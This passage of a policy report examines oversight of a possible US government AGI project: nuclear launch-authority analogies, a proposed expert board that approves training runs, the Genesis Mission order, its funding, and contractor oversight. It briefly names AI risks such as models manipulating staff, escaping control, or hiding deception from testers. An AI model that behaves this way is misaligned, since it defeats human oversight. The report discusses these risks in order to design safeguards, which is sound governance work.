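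An obvious fix would be to require a second person's approval at the top. Knight-Boyle sees several problems with this for nuclear weapons. The second person might be dead or unreachable during an attack, a veto over the commander in chief might be unconstitutional, and the usual candidate, the secretary of defense, is appointed by the president. The first problem matters much less for an AGI training run. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide, while a large training run takes weeks or months and is planned well in advance. The constitutional objection also seems weaker if Congress is setting conditions on a research program rather than restricting the use of force in wartime. The appointment problem is just as serious for an AGI project.

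### Whether subordinates could still refuse

The best defense of the nuclear system is that "sole authority" exaggerates what a president can do in practice. Military lawyers review the plans, officers must refuse unlawful orders, and a launch needs many people's cooperation. The political scientist Peter Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that these people would question and delay an unexpected order to strike. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked why the president was asking about nuclear weapons at all. An impulsive order might well fail at that point.

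Lawyers do most of their work before a crisis. Planners prepare a menu of possible strikes, and lawyers check whether each complies with the law of armed conflict, including its rules on necessity and proportionality. A plan drawn up during a crisis gets a faster review. Legal review has limits even today, because the president does not have to choose from the menu and the officers who judge an order when it arrives are not lawyers.

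Legal review of nuclear orders works partly because there are few options to review. As the Harrises point out, nuclear operators decide little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while people can give an AI system almost any instruction. Lawyers could not read every prompt or every message that AI agents send one another. They could still approve the general purposes a model may be used for, and engineers could build the system to reject all other uses. Much of the legal check would then remain after automation, as long as the leader could not order the engineers to remove the limits.

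The duty to refuse unlawful orders is less dependable than it sounds. An officer who disobeys a lawful order in wartime, wrongly believing it unlawful, can face the death penalty. Officers are also entitled to presume that orders reaching them through the proper channels are legal. Knight-Boyle adds that missile crews in underground bunkers have almost no idea why an order was given. In practice, refusal depends on a few senior officers at the command center and Strategic Command. According to the Congressional Research Service, legal doubts are more likely to lead to discussion and a modified order than to a refusal.

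Orders are even harder to refuse in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that there is not much protection against a president who is "erratic in a war". Weaver argued that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate, and therefore legal, if the president's advisers could show that it would save 170 million Americans. Officials in an AGI race who believed that a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent defeat might similarly defend almost any order as proportionate.

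Military law imposes no duty on an AI system, and nobody can court-martial one. Developers could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more consistently than a frightened officer. But whoever controls the training could remove that behavior or run a copy without it. A leader could also split an unlawful plan into harmless-looking tasks, so that each copy of the model had as little information about the plan as the officers in the bunker. And a model that overruled its commanders whenever it disagreed with them would itself be out of control. The duty to refuse would therefore fall mainly on the engineers who could alter the model, for as long as the project needed them.

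Automation would most weaken the safeguard of needing many people's cooperation, which protects the public today even where no rule requires it. In 1974, when President Nixon was behaving erratically, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. Near the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior officer, asked to be alerted to any such order. Neither man had the legal power to block a launch, and the officers did not have to follow their instructions, but there were officers in the chain of command whom they could ask.

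Aschenbrenner's project would begin with several hundred researchers, any of whom could object, resign or alert Congress. The Harrises expect AI to take over so much of the research that a few people, or even one, could direct a laboratory's most advanced work. In February 2025, staff at one laboratory told them that AI had written as much as half of its code, and the share has risen since. Guards, electricians and data center technicians would remain and could in principle cut the power, but they would be even less likely than a missile crew to know what they were helping to do.

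The Harrises' ban on using persuasive models alone would require a second person to be present. That would help against a rogue operator or a manipulative model, but less against an AI-enabled coup by the project's leader, who could choose both operators. A stronger arrangement would require the consent of people the leader cannot dismiss, perhaps by splitting the model weights or sharing shutdown switches between institutions. It would have to be in place while the project still depended on its staff, since a leader who no longer needed anyone's help would have little reason to accept it. The Harrises say that checks must come early, but neither they nor Aschenbrenner says who would install them or by when.

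## A board that must approve each training run: the "Safety Features" design

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts. The project could not train or use its most powerful models without the board's approval. Of the plans for a national project, this one has the most detailed rules.

Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the paper during a research fellowship, after interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance. Unlike the US-China commission, Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project may have to stop. Its leaders would keep measuring how hard it is to control AI smarter than people. If it looked too hard, they would give up the race and negotiate with rivals.

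### Four checkpoints for one model

If the project wants to train a model with more computing power than it has ever used, the engineers must take their plan to the board before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They present a safety case, and a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe if the run goes ahead. The run starts only if a supermajority of the board agrees.

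The board votes again after pre-training, before the engineers begin post-training, which improves the model at particular tasks and trains it to behave safely. It votes a third time before internal deployment, and again whenever the engineers want to expand the model's permissions, for example by connecting it to the internet or trusting it with critical decisions.

At every checkpoint, the engineers have the burden of proving to the board that the model is safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, puts a similar burden on reactor designers. They must show that their reactor would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set comparable limits for AI.

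Nobody yet knows how to calculate such a figure for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that engineers may be able to build very advanced models before they can write watertight safety cases for them, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. If the board applied the rule strictly, the pause could last until the science improved. A government that had founded the project to beat China would find that hard to accept and would press the board to approve weaker safety cases. Whether the board resisted would depend largely on who its members were and how secure they felt in their posts.

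Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves open the size of the board and of the supermajority, but suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions, such as changing what the engineers must report. On a board of five, three members could then reduce the information that all five need when they vote on a training run.

The board's main power over training applies when a model crosses "a new compute threshold", but better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. For reporting, Hastings-Woodhouse prefers effective compute, a measure that accounts for such improvements. It would make sense to use it for the votes too. The list also has no checkpoint for releasing a model outside the project, whether to the public, an ally or the armed forces.

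The board would also decide how far AI may take over the project's own research. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a firm limit on how much models can speed up the work. If models made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours on review to keep up.

### Who can stop a run

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once by contacting a designated colleague, who would carry out the instruction without asking anyone else. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

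The employee would then have about an hour to send a written justification to the internal compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the concern credible, they would pass it to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

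A spy, or an employee who opposed the whole project, could abuse the power to halt a run immediately. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and the safety teams would decide quickly. That would be enough if dangers developed over days, but not if a model could improve itself beyond human control within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls that possibility speculative but not thoroughly refuted, and treats an immediate halt as the most cautious policy. The harm from an unnecessary halt seems small, since it would delay a run that lasts weeks by about an hour, and the colleague on duty would notice if the same person kept asking for one.

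The president could also order an immediate halt, perhaps because of a diplomatic crisis that the engineers knew nothing about. The data center would have no connection to outside networks, so the president would have to go through the same colleague on duty instead of using a remote switch. Only the board could approve a restart, after hearing a new safety case. The best idea in the design is that one worried person can stop the work, but several people must agree to restart it.

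The restriction on restarting would be purely legal, however. The board would hold no password or key, so if the president told the engineers to restart without a vote, the board would depend on them to refuse or on a court to intervene. The staff's power to halt also applies to training runs. If a model were already in use inside the project, Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board order the project to stop using it. The proposal would also require every safety case to include a plan for emergencies after deployment.

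### How the board would learn of problems

The engineers would have to report at regular intervals (such as every three months), after each large increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote the paper, OpenAI's own rules required new tests after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase. The project would set its reporting thresholds well below the level at which it had to pause, so that the board had some warning.

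Urgent reports would go through a system like CRITIC, which American officials have used since 1959 to warn the president and other leaders of national security threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The engineers' reports would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the audit and risk-monitoring teams. Hastings-Woodhouse does not include Congress as a recipient.

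Engineers who disagreed with their managers about safety could use a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a process that settles the dispute, like the NRC's, whereas some agencies only require managers to hear the dissenting opinion. At the NRC, a panel of three reviews the complaint, and the employee can appeal. The panelists ideally have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. At the AGI project, members of the audit team might sit on the panel, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

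Staff who used the channel might have little legal protection. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, has said that whether existing law covers dissent channels is "untested". A separate law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that a model was deceiving its testers might be right to worry but unable to prove a specific danger. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore suggests that Congress consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

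The Pentagon's inspector general could examine the project if it ran under a defense contract, but probably has too few people who understand AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. The office would look for failures in the safety work, such as a training method that teaches a model to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. Its reports to Congress could become lawmakers' main source of information about the project, although secrecy rules might limit what the office could see and publish.

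The risk-monitoring team would estimate danger but have no part in deciding what to do about it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this distinction from a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which warned that officials who weigh costs and benefits can distort estimates of risk. The council did not recommend separate staffs because it feared they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the pressure of an international race justifies a separate team, and proposes weekly meetings to keep people in touch. The estimates would be rough, since experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but having them in writing would let the inspector general check later how much risk the board had knowingly accepted.

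### Finding the experts

Civilians would lead the board, and its members would be technical experts with full votes, unlike the physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee. Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointments mainly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), whose members the Senate confirms and which limits how many seats any one party can hold. By law, DNFSB members must also be "respected experts" in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people to help the president choose nominees.

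The DNFSB can only make recommendations, so Hastings-Woodhouse looks to the NRC for the board's powers. The NRC's five commissioners set binding rules, and its nearly 3,000 employees do most of the daily oversight of the country's 54 nuclear power plants. An AGI project would be much more centralized, so Hastings-Woodhouse thinks its board could make the important decisions itself.

Experts on AI risk are harder to identify. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She warns against choosing board members for their publications on machine learning. Better candidates might come from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, or from the Pentagon's weapons testers.

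But the same survey found that familiarity with these ideas strongly predicted how people judged the risk. A president who wanted to move fast could call such a board biased and nominate experts who were less worried. The law would need a fairly precise definition of expertise to prevent that.

The DNFSB's recent troubles show how little an advisory board can do when the department it oversees stops cooperating. The board had not had all five members since before the pandemic. Its chair retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). By late October it had one member. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that nonprofit groups had warned the board could not issue formal recommendations or hold hearings without a quorum.

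In a letter to Congress in July 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) described the worst access problems in its history. The Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight of the board's requests in six months, including some for access to meetings and reports that had been open to the board's staff for years. The department called some of this material "pre-decisional" and said a schedule of nuclear experiments went beyond the board's mission. Because of the wider access problems, the board could not review the electrical testers that the Pantex plant in Texas uses to help protect nuclear explosives from stray current.

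The law already required the energy secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access", and the secretary had not answered the board's complaints. That summer the board also stopped posting its inspectors' routine reports while it and the department reviewed their sensitivity, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that in late November the board still lacked full access to the government's nuclear site in Nevada.

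An AGI board with binding powers would be in a stronger position because it could refuse to approve the next stage if the engineers withheld test results. The Department of Energy can keep running its plants when the DNFSB has no quorum, but an AGI project that needed its board's votes would have to stop, so a president who wanted it to continue would have a reason to nominate members.

Quarrels among its members could also deadlock an AGI board. The GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that earlier reviews had largely blamed the DNFSB's declining effectiveness on bad relations among its members. Deadlock would be safe in the short run, since no training run could go ahead without approval, but Congress might lose patience and take away the board's veto.

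### Safe for whom?

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board, as far as possible, to judging whether a model is technically safe. "The wider policy establishment" and a planning division, possibly inside the Pentagon, would decide how to use the model against a foreign rival and whether to negotiate with one. This separation makes sense because a few unelected experts who controlled both the most powerful AI and the country's strategy would themselves be dangerous, and because knowing how to test a model does not qualify anyone to run foreign policy. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two kinds of decision overlap, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk the board accepts.

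The harder problem is a model that is technically safe but controlled by someone who wants to abuse it. For example, a president might want to use the model to search Americans' private messages for political opponents. The board would have to vote on giving the model access to the messages, but its job would be to judge whether the model would follow instructions and stay under control, so an obedient model would pass. As engineers got better at making models follow orders, this kind of use would become easier to approve, and a member who objected on political grounds would be going beyond the board's remit.

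Hastings-Woodhouse calls the risk that a government project would concentrate power "beyond the scope" of the paper, but urges others to take it seriously. Hastings-Woodhouse still suggests that the project might tolerate a higher risk of concentrated power than of irreversible loss of control over AI. The crises that the planning division should prepare for also include an attempt by people inside the project to seize power, which the government might answer with an emergency shutdown or military force. Those responses could work against a rogue director, but the president would command the military. A paper on technical safety can reasonably leave this problem out, but a law creating the project would have to address it.

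### Dismissing the board

The board's veto would be much weaker if the president could fire anyone who used it. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how to appoint members but proposes no rule on dismissing them. For decades, Congress's standard solution was to let the president remove members of certain commissions only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

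That protection was already failing when the paper appeared in September 2025. Three months earlier, President Trump had fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. No president had done so since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The dismissal e-mail gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

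The U.S. Supreme Court then settled the main legal question in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission because her service did not fit the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. They held that the president must be able to fire at will officials who exercise the president's executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts defended this as a form of accountability, arguing that voters can blame the president for what officials do only if the president is free to fire them. That works less well for a secret project, because voters cannot judge decisions they never hear about.

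Hastings-Woodhouse considered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the closest precedent for a binding board. The NRC has now lost its independence and is under direct presidential control, with no exception for nuclear safety, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026).

An AGI board would probably be in the same position. It would restrain the government's own project, whereas the ruling concerned an agency that regulates private companies. Supporters could cite that difference, but it may weaken their case, since running a government program is closer to the core of a president's job than regulating business. In a separate case, the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve because of a historical tradition dating back to the early national banks, but a new AI board has no such history.

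The ruling leaves more room for boards that only investigate and advise. Roberts noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may not count as executive power, although Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part of the opinion. Congress could therefore give an AGI board binding powers, or perhaps protect its members from dismissal, but it probably could not do both, and the design needs both.

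A law protecting board members from dismissal by the president could backfire. In earlier cases, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down only the clause on dismissal and left the rest of the law in force. If it did the same here, the board would keep its authority over training runs, but the president would control the board.

Congress still has other ways to slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. These could work well together. Suppose the law gives the board five seats and requires four votes to approve a training run, however many members are serving. If the president fires two members who voted against a run, the remaining three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a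 replacement, so the dismissals delay the run.

If the law instead required approval by two thirds of the members present, with no minimum attendance, those three could approve the run the same afternoon. The wording of the voting rule would matter almost as much as the protection the Court took away.

This would help only if the Senate were willing to reject a compliant nominee, and it would not stop members from voting yes to keep their jobs. The engineers who can halt a run may also be at risk of being fired. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language on firing subordinates was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for the rules that protect ordinary federal workers. Other precedents still protect those workers, but if the Court abandoned those precedents too, a president could fire a government engineer for stopping a training run.

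## The Genesis Mission order

The Genesis Mission is a working federal program, unlike the board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, which is only a proposal. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the program to the Manhattan Project, but its aim is to apply AI to science, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

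The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The order directs the department to connect its computers with robotic laboratories and the government's scientific data in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular fields, such as fusion or biotechnology, and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. One project, GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

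The order lacks controls such as a board of experts to approve training, but this matters less for a grid simulator than it would for an AGI project. However, the order does not forbid a more general model. It requires the platform to support "large-scale model training", and the president could change the platform's purpose with another order. The main obstacle for now is the mission's budget. The technology policy think tank IFP notes that industry has invested more than $100 billion in new AI data centers, far more than the mission has to spend.

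### Who decides

The order makes the secretary of energy, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the mission within the department, including setting priorities and operating the platform. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership", coordinates the other agencies and issues guidance to them. The secretary may appoint a "senior political appointee" to oversee daily operations. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, has the title of director.

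Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) note in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the order directs only the Department of Energy to take specific actions, so they expected cooperation between agencies to depend largely on Congress. Many other agencies have nevertheless joined. The department counted 20 participants by November 2026, and in his July testimony to the House Science Committee, Kratsios (2026) called the mission "the central hub for the entire Federal government" in this field.

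Wright and Kratsios also choose the scientific problems. The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 "challenges of national importance", and gave the science adviser another 30 days to work with other agencies to expand it. The secretary must review the list every year. The order contains no similar procedure for deciding whether to train a particular model. It sets no threshold of computing power and requires no safety case or vote, so a training run could presumably begin whenever the secretary's staff gave a team enough computer time.

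The order's closest provision to a deployment rule covers access to the platform. The secretary must establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of anyone seeking access, and strict rules for outside collaborators who handle the platform's data and models. The secretary decides what those standards are. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted that the order did not settle who would get access, or whether the platform would serve science broadly or mainly national security.

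Vetting is useful against spies, but it does not measure what a model can do. Sokhansanj and Arnold give the example of biology, where AI and automated laboratories could make it easier to enhance a dangerous pathogen. Trump ordered new rules for risky biological research in May 2025, and several were unfinished when he issued the Genesis order that November. The Genesis order does not require work on biological models to wait for those rules.

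Every official with a role in the mission works for the president, who can dismiss any of them. The Senate has some influence because it must confirm the secretary and the under secretary. But the order lets the secretary put someone the Senate has not confirmed in charge of daily operations. The order also says that it creates no right enforceable in court, so a scientist who thought the vetting was careless could not sue under it.

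### The yearly report

Section 6 of the order requires the secretary to report to the president within a year and annually after that. The report must cover six subjects:

1. the platform's operational status and capabilities;
2. progress in connecting the national laboratories and other research partners;
3. user engagement, including student researchers and training;
4. research results, such as publications and prototypes;
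5. public-private partnerships and what they have produced;
6. any further legal authority or help from other agencies that the mission needs.

None of the six subjects covers model safety, misuse or who may use the platform. The third comes closest to covering access, but a secretary could satisfy it by counting users and training courses. A conscientious secretary might mention a dangerous ability under the first, though the order does not require it. Under the sixth, the secretary can request more power, but none of the six requires the secretary to address whether any of the work should stop.

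The report goes to the president through Kratsios, the science adviser, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. Kratsios therefore handles an evaluation of a program he helps lead. This is normal for an internal management report, but the order requires no other kind of report. It does not create a board or require reports to Congress. The department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can still investigate the mission under their general powers.

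The order has no end date either. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor". This president or a later one could revoke the order at any time, but nobody has to decide periodically whether it should continue.

The first report was due by November 24, 2026. On that day the department published a fact sheet that covers some of the same topics. In it, the department reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions and says it has switched on Lux, the mission's first supercomputer. As of December 5, the report does not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether Trump has received it. The order does not require anyone to publish the report, so Congress could learn less from it than from the fact sheet.

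### Congress and the money

Funding has been the effective check on the Genesis Mission so far. An executive order cannot provide new funds or legal powers, as Sokhansanj and Arnold stress, and this one is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

Before the order was issued, the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill gave the department $150 million through September 2026 for "transformational artificial intelligence models". According to IFP, it gave another $115 million to the department's nuclear weapons agency. The law also calls for "self-improving" models, with uses such as designing more efficient chips. The term might describe a model that engineers retrain on new laboratory results, or one that helps build its own successor. The second would be much more dangerous, but the yearly report does not have to distinguish between them.

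The department soon committed more than the law had provided. It announced $320 million in awards within about two weeks of the order (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*) and offered another $293 million in March 2026. IFP found that most of this came from the department's regular annual budget, including money the national laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. The department could therefore start a large program before Congress had voted on it as a program.

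For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the mission and pay for new supercomputers. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) explains that the administration took the $1.2 billion from the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. The total request for all the offices under Gil rose by only $116 million.

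House appropriators gave the new office no money. They put about $8.5 billion into the Office of Science instead, nearly $1.4 billion more than the administration had requested. A House Appropriations Committee summary still lists support for the mission among the uses of that money. But the appropriators wanted control over how the department paid for the mission. Their committee told the department to keep Genesis work in line with the "original purpose and intent" of the programs that fund it, according to Kuo (2026) in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*.

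The committee also said the department must not start new programs by moving money between accounts, and must promptly tell the committee when it needs to move money. Another instruction bars the department from interfering with communication by the people and institutions it funds, or penalizing them for it. That could matter as much as the spending rules if a laboratory scientist wanted to warn Congress about a model.

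The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on November 12. It recommends capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at roughly $467.8 million, according to Wilkinson. This is about 39 percent of the $1.2 billion request, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same work. A cap would also make it harder for the department to enlarge the mission by relabeling other research. The figure comes from a statement accompanying the bill. Such statements are not usually legally binding, but agencies mostly follow them because the same committees will write the next budget.

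Wilkinson reported that both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion request, but Congress has not yet passed a final budget for the year. As of December 5, the department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

The Department of Energy's budget is only part of the mission's funding. In July 2026 the Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. The 2027 amount is larger than the request that Congress turned down. Congress also votes on military spending, but in a different bill, so the Senate's ceiling on the energy offices would not limit the Defense Department's contribution.

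Other contributions do not pass through Congress. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. The department also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan in June, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). To learn the mission's full size, a lawmaker would have to add up several agencies' budgets and ask separately about these outside contributions.

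### Has the mission diverted research funds?

Wright defended the mission before the House Science Committee on June 10, 2026, his first appearance there in more than 16 months in office. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Wright denied that the mission takes money from the Office of Science's programs, arguing that its AI tools help every scientific field. Gil also disputed reports of diverted funds in a November interview (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

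IFP's account supports Foster on where the money came from, while Wright mostly answered by describing what it would buy. A biologist could lose a grant to the mission and still benefit from one of its models. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on the field. The 2027 request would have cut biological and environmental research by 54 percent, to $396 million. Wright told the committee that Genesis would greatly improve hurricane forecasts, but House appropriators apparently thought the cut was too deep and set the research program's budget at $800 million.

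Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the Genesis Mission should be one part of federal research and should not replace the work of other agencies.

Foster also complained about lost expertise. In September 2025 the department had replaced six discipline-specific scientific advisory committees with a single one. Foster said that the department now seemed to announce projects "without the independent set of eyes". Wright replied that it heard from more people than before, at least about fusion. Even if those people give good advice, informal conversations leave Congress with less to examine than a committee's written recommendations would.

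Another exchange at the hearing raised doubts about Congress's power of the purse. The GAO had just reported that the department's figures for its 2025 funding did not fully match what Congress had appropriated. Money had moved from wind and solar power to water and geothermal energy. The GAO found that any spending above the appropriated amounts would be illegal. Wright said the matter was with OMB. The dispute did not involve Genesis, but a ceiling on Genesis would also depend on the department's willingness to observe it.

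Congress has learned a fair amount about the mission, though the mission has no formal duty to report to it. Gil testified in December 2025, Wright in June 2026 and Kratsios in July. Gil also told Wilkinson that he gives the relevant committees demonstrations and technical help. Officials who need money have a good reason to keep lawmakers informed, but also a reason to show them the successes. Zhang's account of the June hearing mentions no question about the safety or misuse of the mission's models.

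It is also hard for Congress to judge the results. The mission's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. When Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked how the department would measure that, Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether $1 trillion bought $2 trillion worth of research. IFP urged the department to concentrate on a few measurable goals, and urged Congress to fund the mission once it had them. "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," it wrote, referring to the mission's list of challenges, which has since grown to 33.

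### Would the GENESIS Act add oversight?

Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced the *GENESIS Act* (H.R. 6360, 2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives eight days after Trump signed the order. Apart from its title, the bill is a single sentence, which provides that the order "shall have the force and effect of law" regardless of any other law or executive order.

The bill adds no oversight. The yearly report would still cover the same six subjects and go only to the president, and there would still be no board and no end date. Congress would be adopting the president's text unchanged, although it could have added a sentence requiring that it also receive the report.

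It would, however, make the order harder to change, because a president could no longer revoke it alone and ending the mission would take another act of Congress. This would help accountability in one way, since no president could lawfully drop the requirement to vet the platform's users. But it would also prevent a future president from ending the mission alone if they thought it had become dangerous. Congress could still withhold funding, because the order would remain subject to appropriations.

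A court would probably not read the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" as overriding most other laws. On its own, the phrase could let the mission override privacy or safety laws that got in its way. But the order repeatedly tells officials to act consistently with applicable law, and the bill would give those instructions legal force too, so a court would probably read the two together. A more careful bill would not leave the question to a court.

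The bill had two cosponsors, both Republicans, and had not moved beyond its introduction, according to AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*. Gil told Axios in June that the mission still needed a bipartisan law to survive political changes. Unless Congress passes H.R. 6360 before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

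## Laboratories and companies that would run the work under contract

Few of the scientists working on the Genesis Mission are federal employees. The Department of Energy hires universities and companies to run 16 of its 17 national laboratories under the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) model. An AGI project might well use contractors too, especially if the department supervised it, as the Harrises expected.

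### How a contractor runs a national laboratory

The government owns the site and the accelerators at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois. The scientists work for Fermi Forward Discovery Group, which has a contract worth up to $5 billion to run the laboratory (Edwards, 2024). The University of California runs Berkeley Lab under a similar arrangement. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231* requires the university to manage the laboratory and carry out the missions the department assigns.

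The government covers the contractor's costs and adds a fee that depends on how well the Department of Energy thinks the contractor has performed. At Fermilab, the department may pay the fee provisionally, and the contractor must refund any part it does not earn. A federal site office monitors the work, and its contracting officer can give the contractor binding instructions. An order to begin a training run would therefore probably pass through that officer to the laboratory's director and then to the engineers.

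The contractor would hire, pay and dismiss the engineers, so federal civil service rules on merit hiring and appeals against dismissal would not apply to them. If an engineer hid a test result, the department would have to press the contractor to act.

The contractor also does much of the monitoring. The Department of Energy expects its major contractors to check their own work, rank the problems they find and fix them, and site offices use the results to decide where to look more closely. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) examined this system at three nuclear cleanup sites. Federal officials at two, Hanford and Idaho, had judged their contractors' systems effective without defining "effective". At Hanford, the contractor's own review found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40 percent of a sample of its most serious problems.

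The department's internal reviewers reported in 2024 that contractors had mishandled a quarter of about 4,000 problems at nine sites. Four contractors had recorded hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as suggestions or optional improvements, and fixed them late or not at all. An AI contractor could similarly log a model's attempt to deceive its testers as a minor bug. Federal officials might find that harder to catch, because there is no agreed limit for deception comparable to the legal limits for radiation exposure.

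GAO has kept the Department of Energy's contract management on its list of high-risk government programs since 1990. It removed the Office of Science from the listing after that office improved, but the cleanup office and the nuclear weapons agency remain on it. The weapons agency's laboratories already use OpenAI's models, which run on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos.

The fee has been a weak form of discipline. An earlier GAO review found that the department spent about $193 billion on these management contracts over ten years and awarded more than 90 percent of the available performance incentives. Most contractors may have done well, but a fee that they nearly always collect does little to punish the ones that do badly.

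Contractors also pass much of the money to subcontractors, which the federal government oversees less directly. In fiscal year 2016, they passed on about $6.9 billion of the $23.6 billion in the department's largest contracts, according to GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2019). A company that supplied an AI model might be a subcontractor, and the site office would then have no direct contract with it.

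### The agreements with AI companies

The Genesis Mission brings in companies through a consortium, memorandums of understanding and funded projects. The department launched the consortium in February 2026. By July it included all 17 laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites and 41 outside organizations, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Gil told Wilkinson in November that about 70 organizations were taking part. Part of industry's $2.5 billion pledge comes as tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. In return, consortium members get access to the department's data, expertise and equipment, according to IFP.

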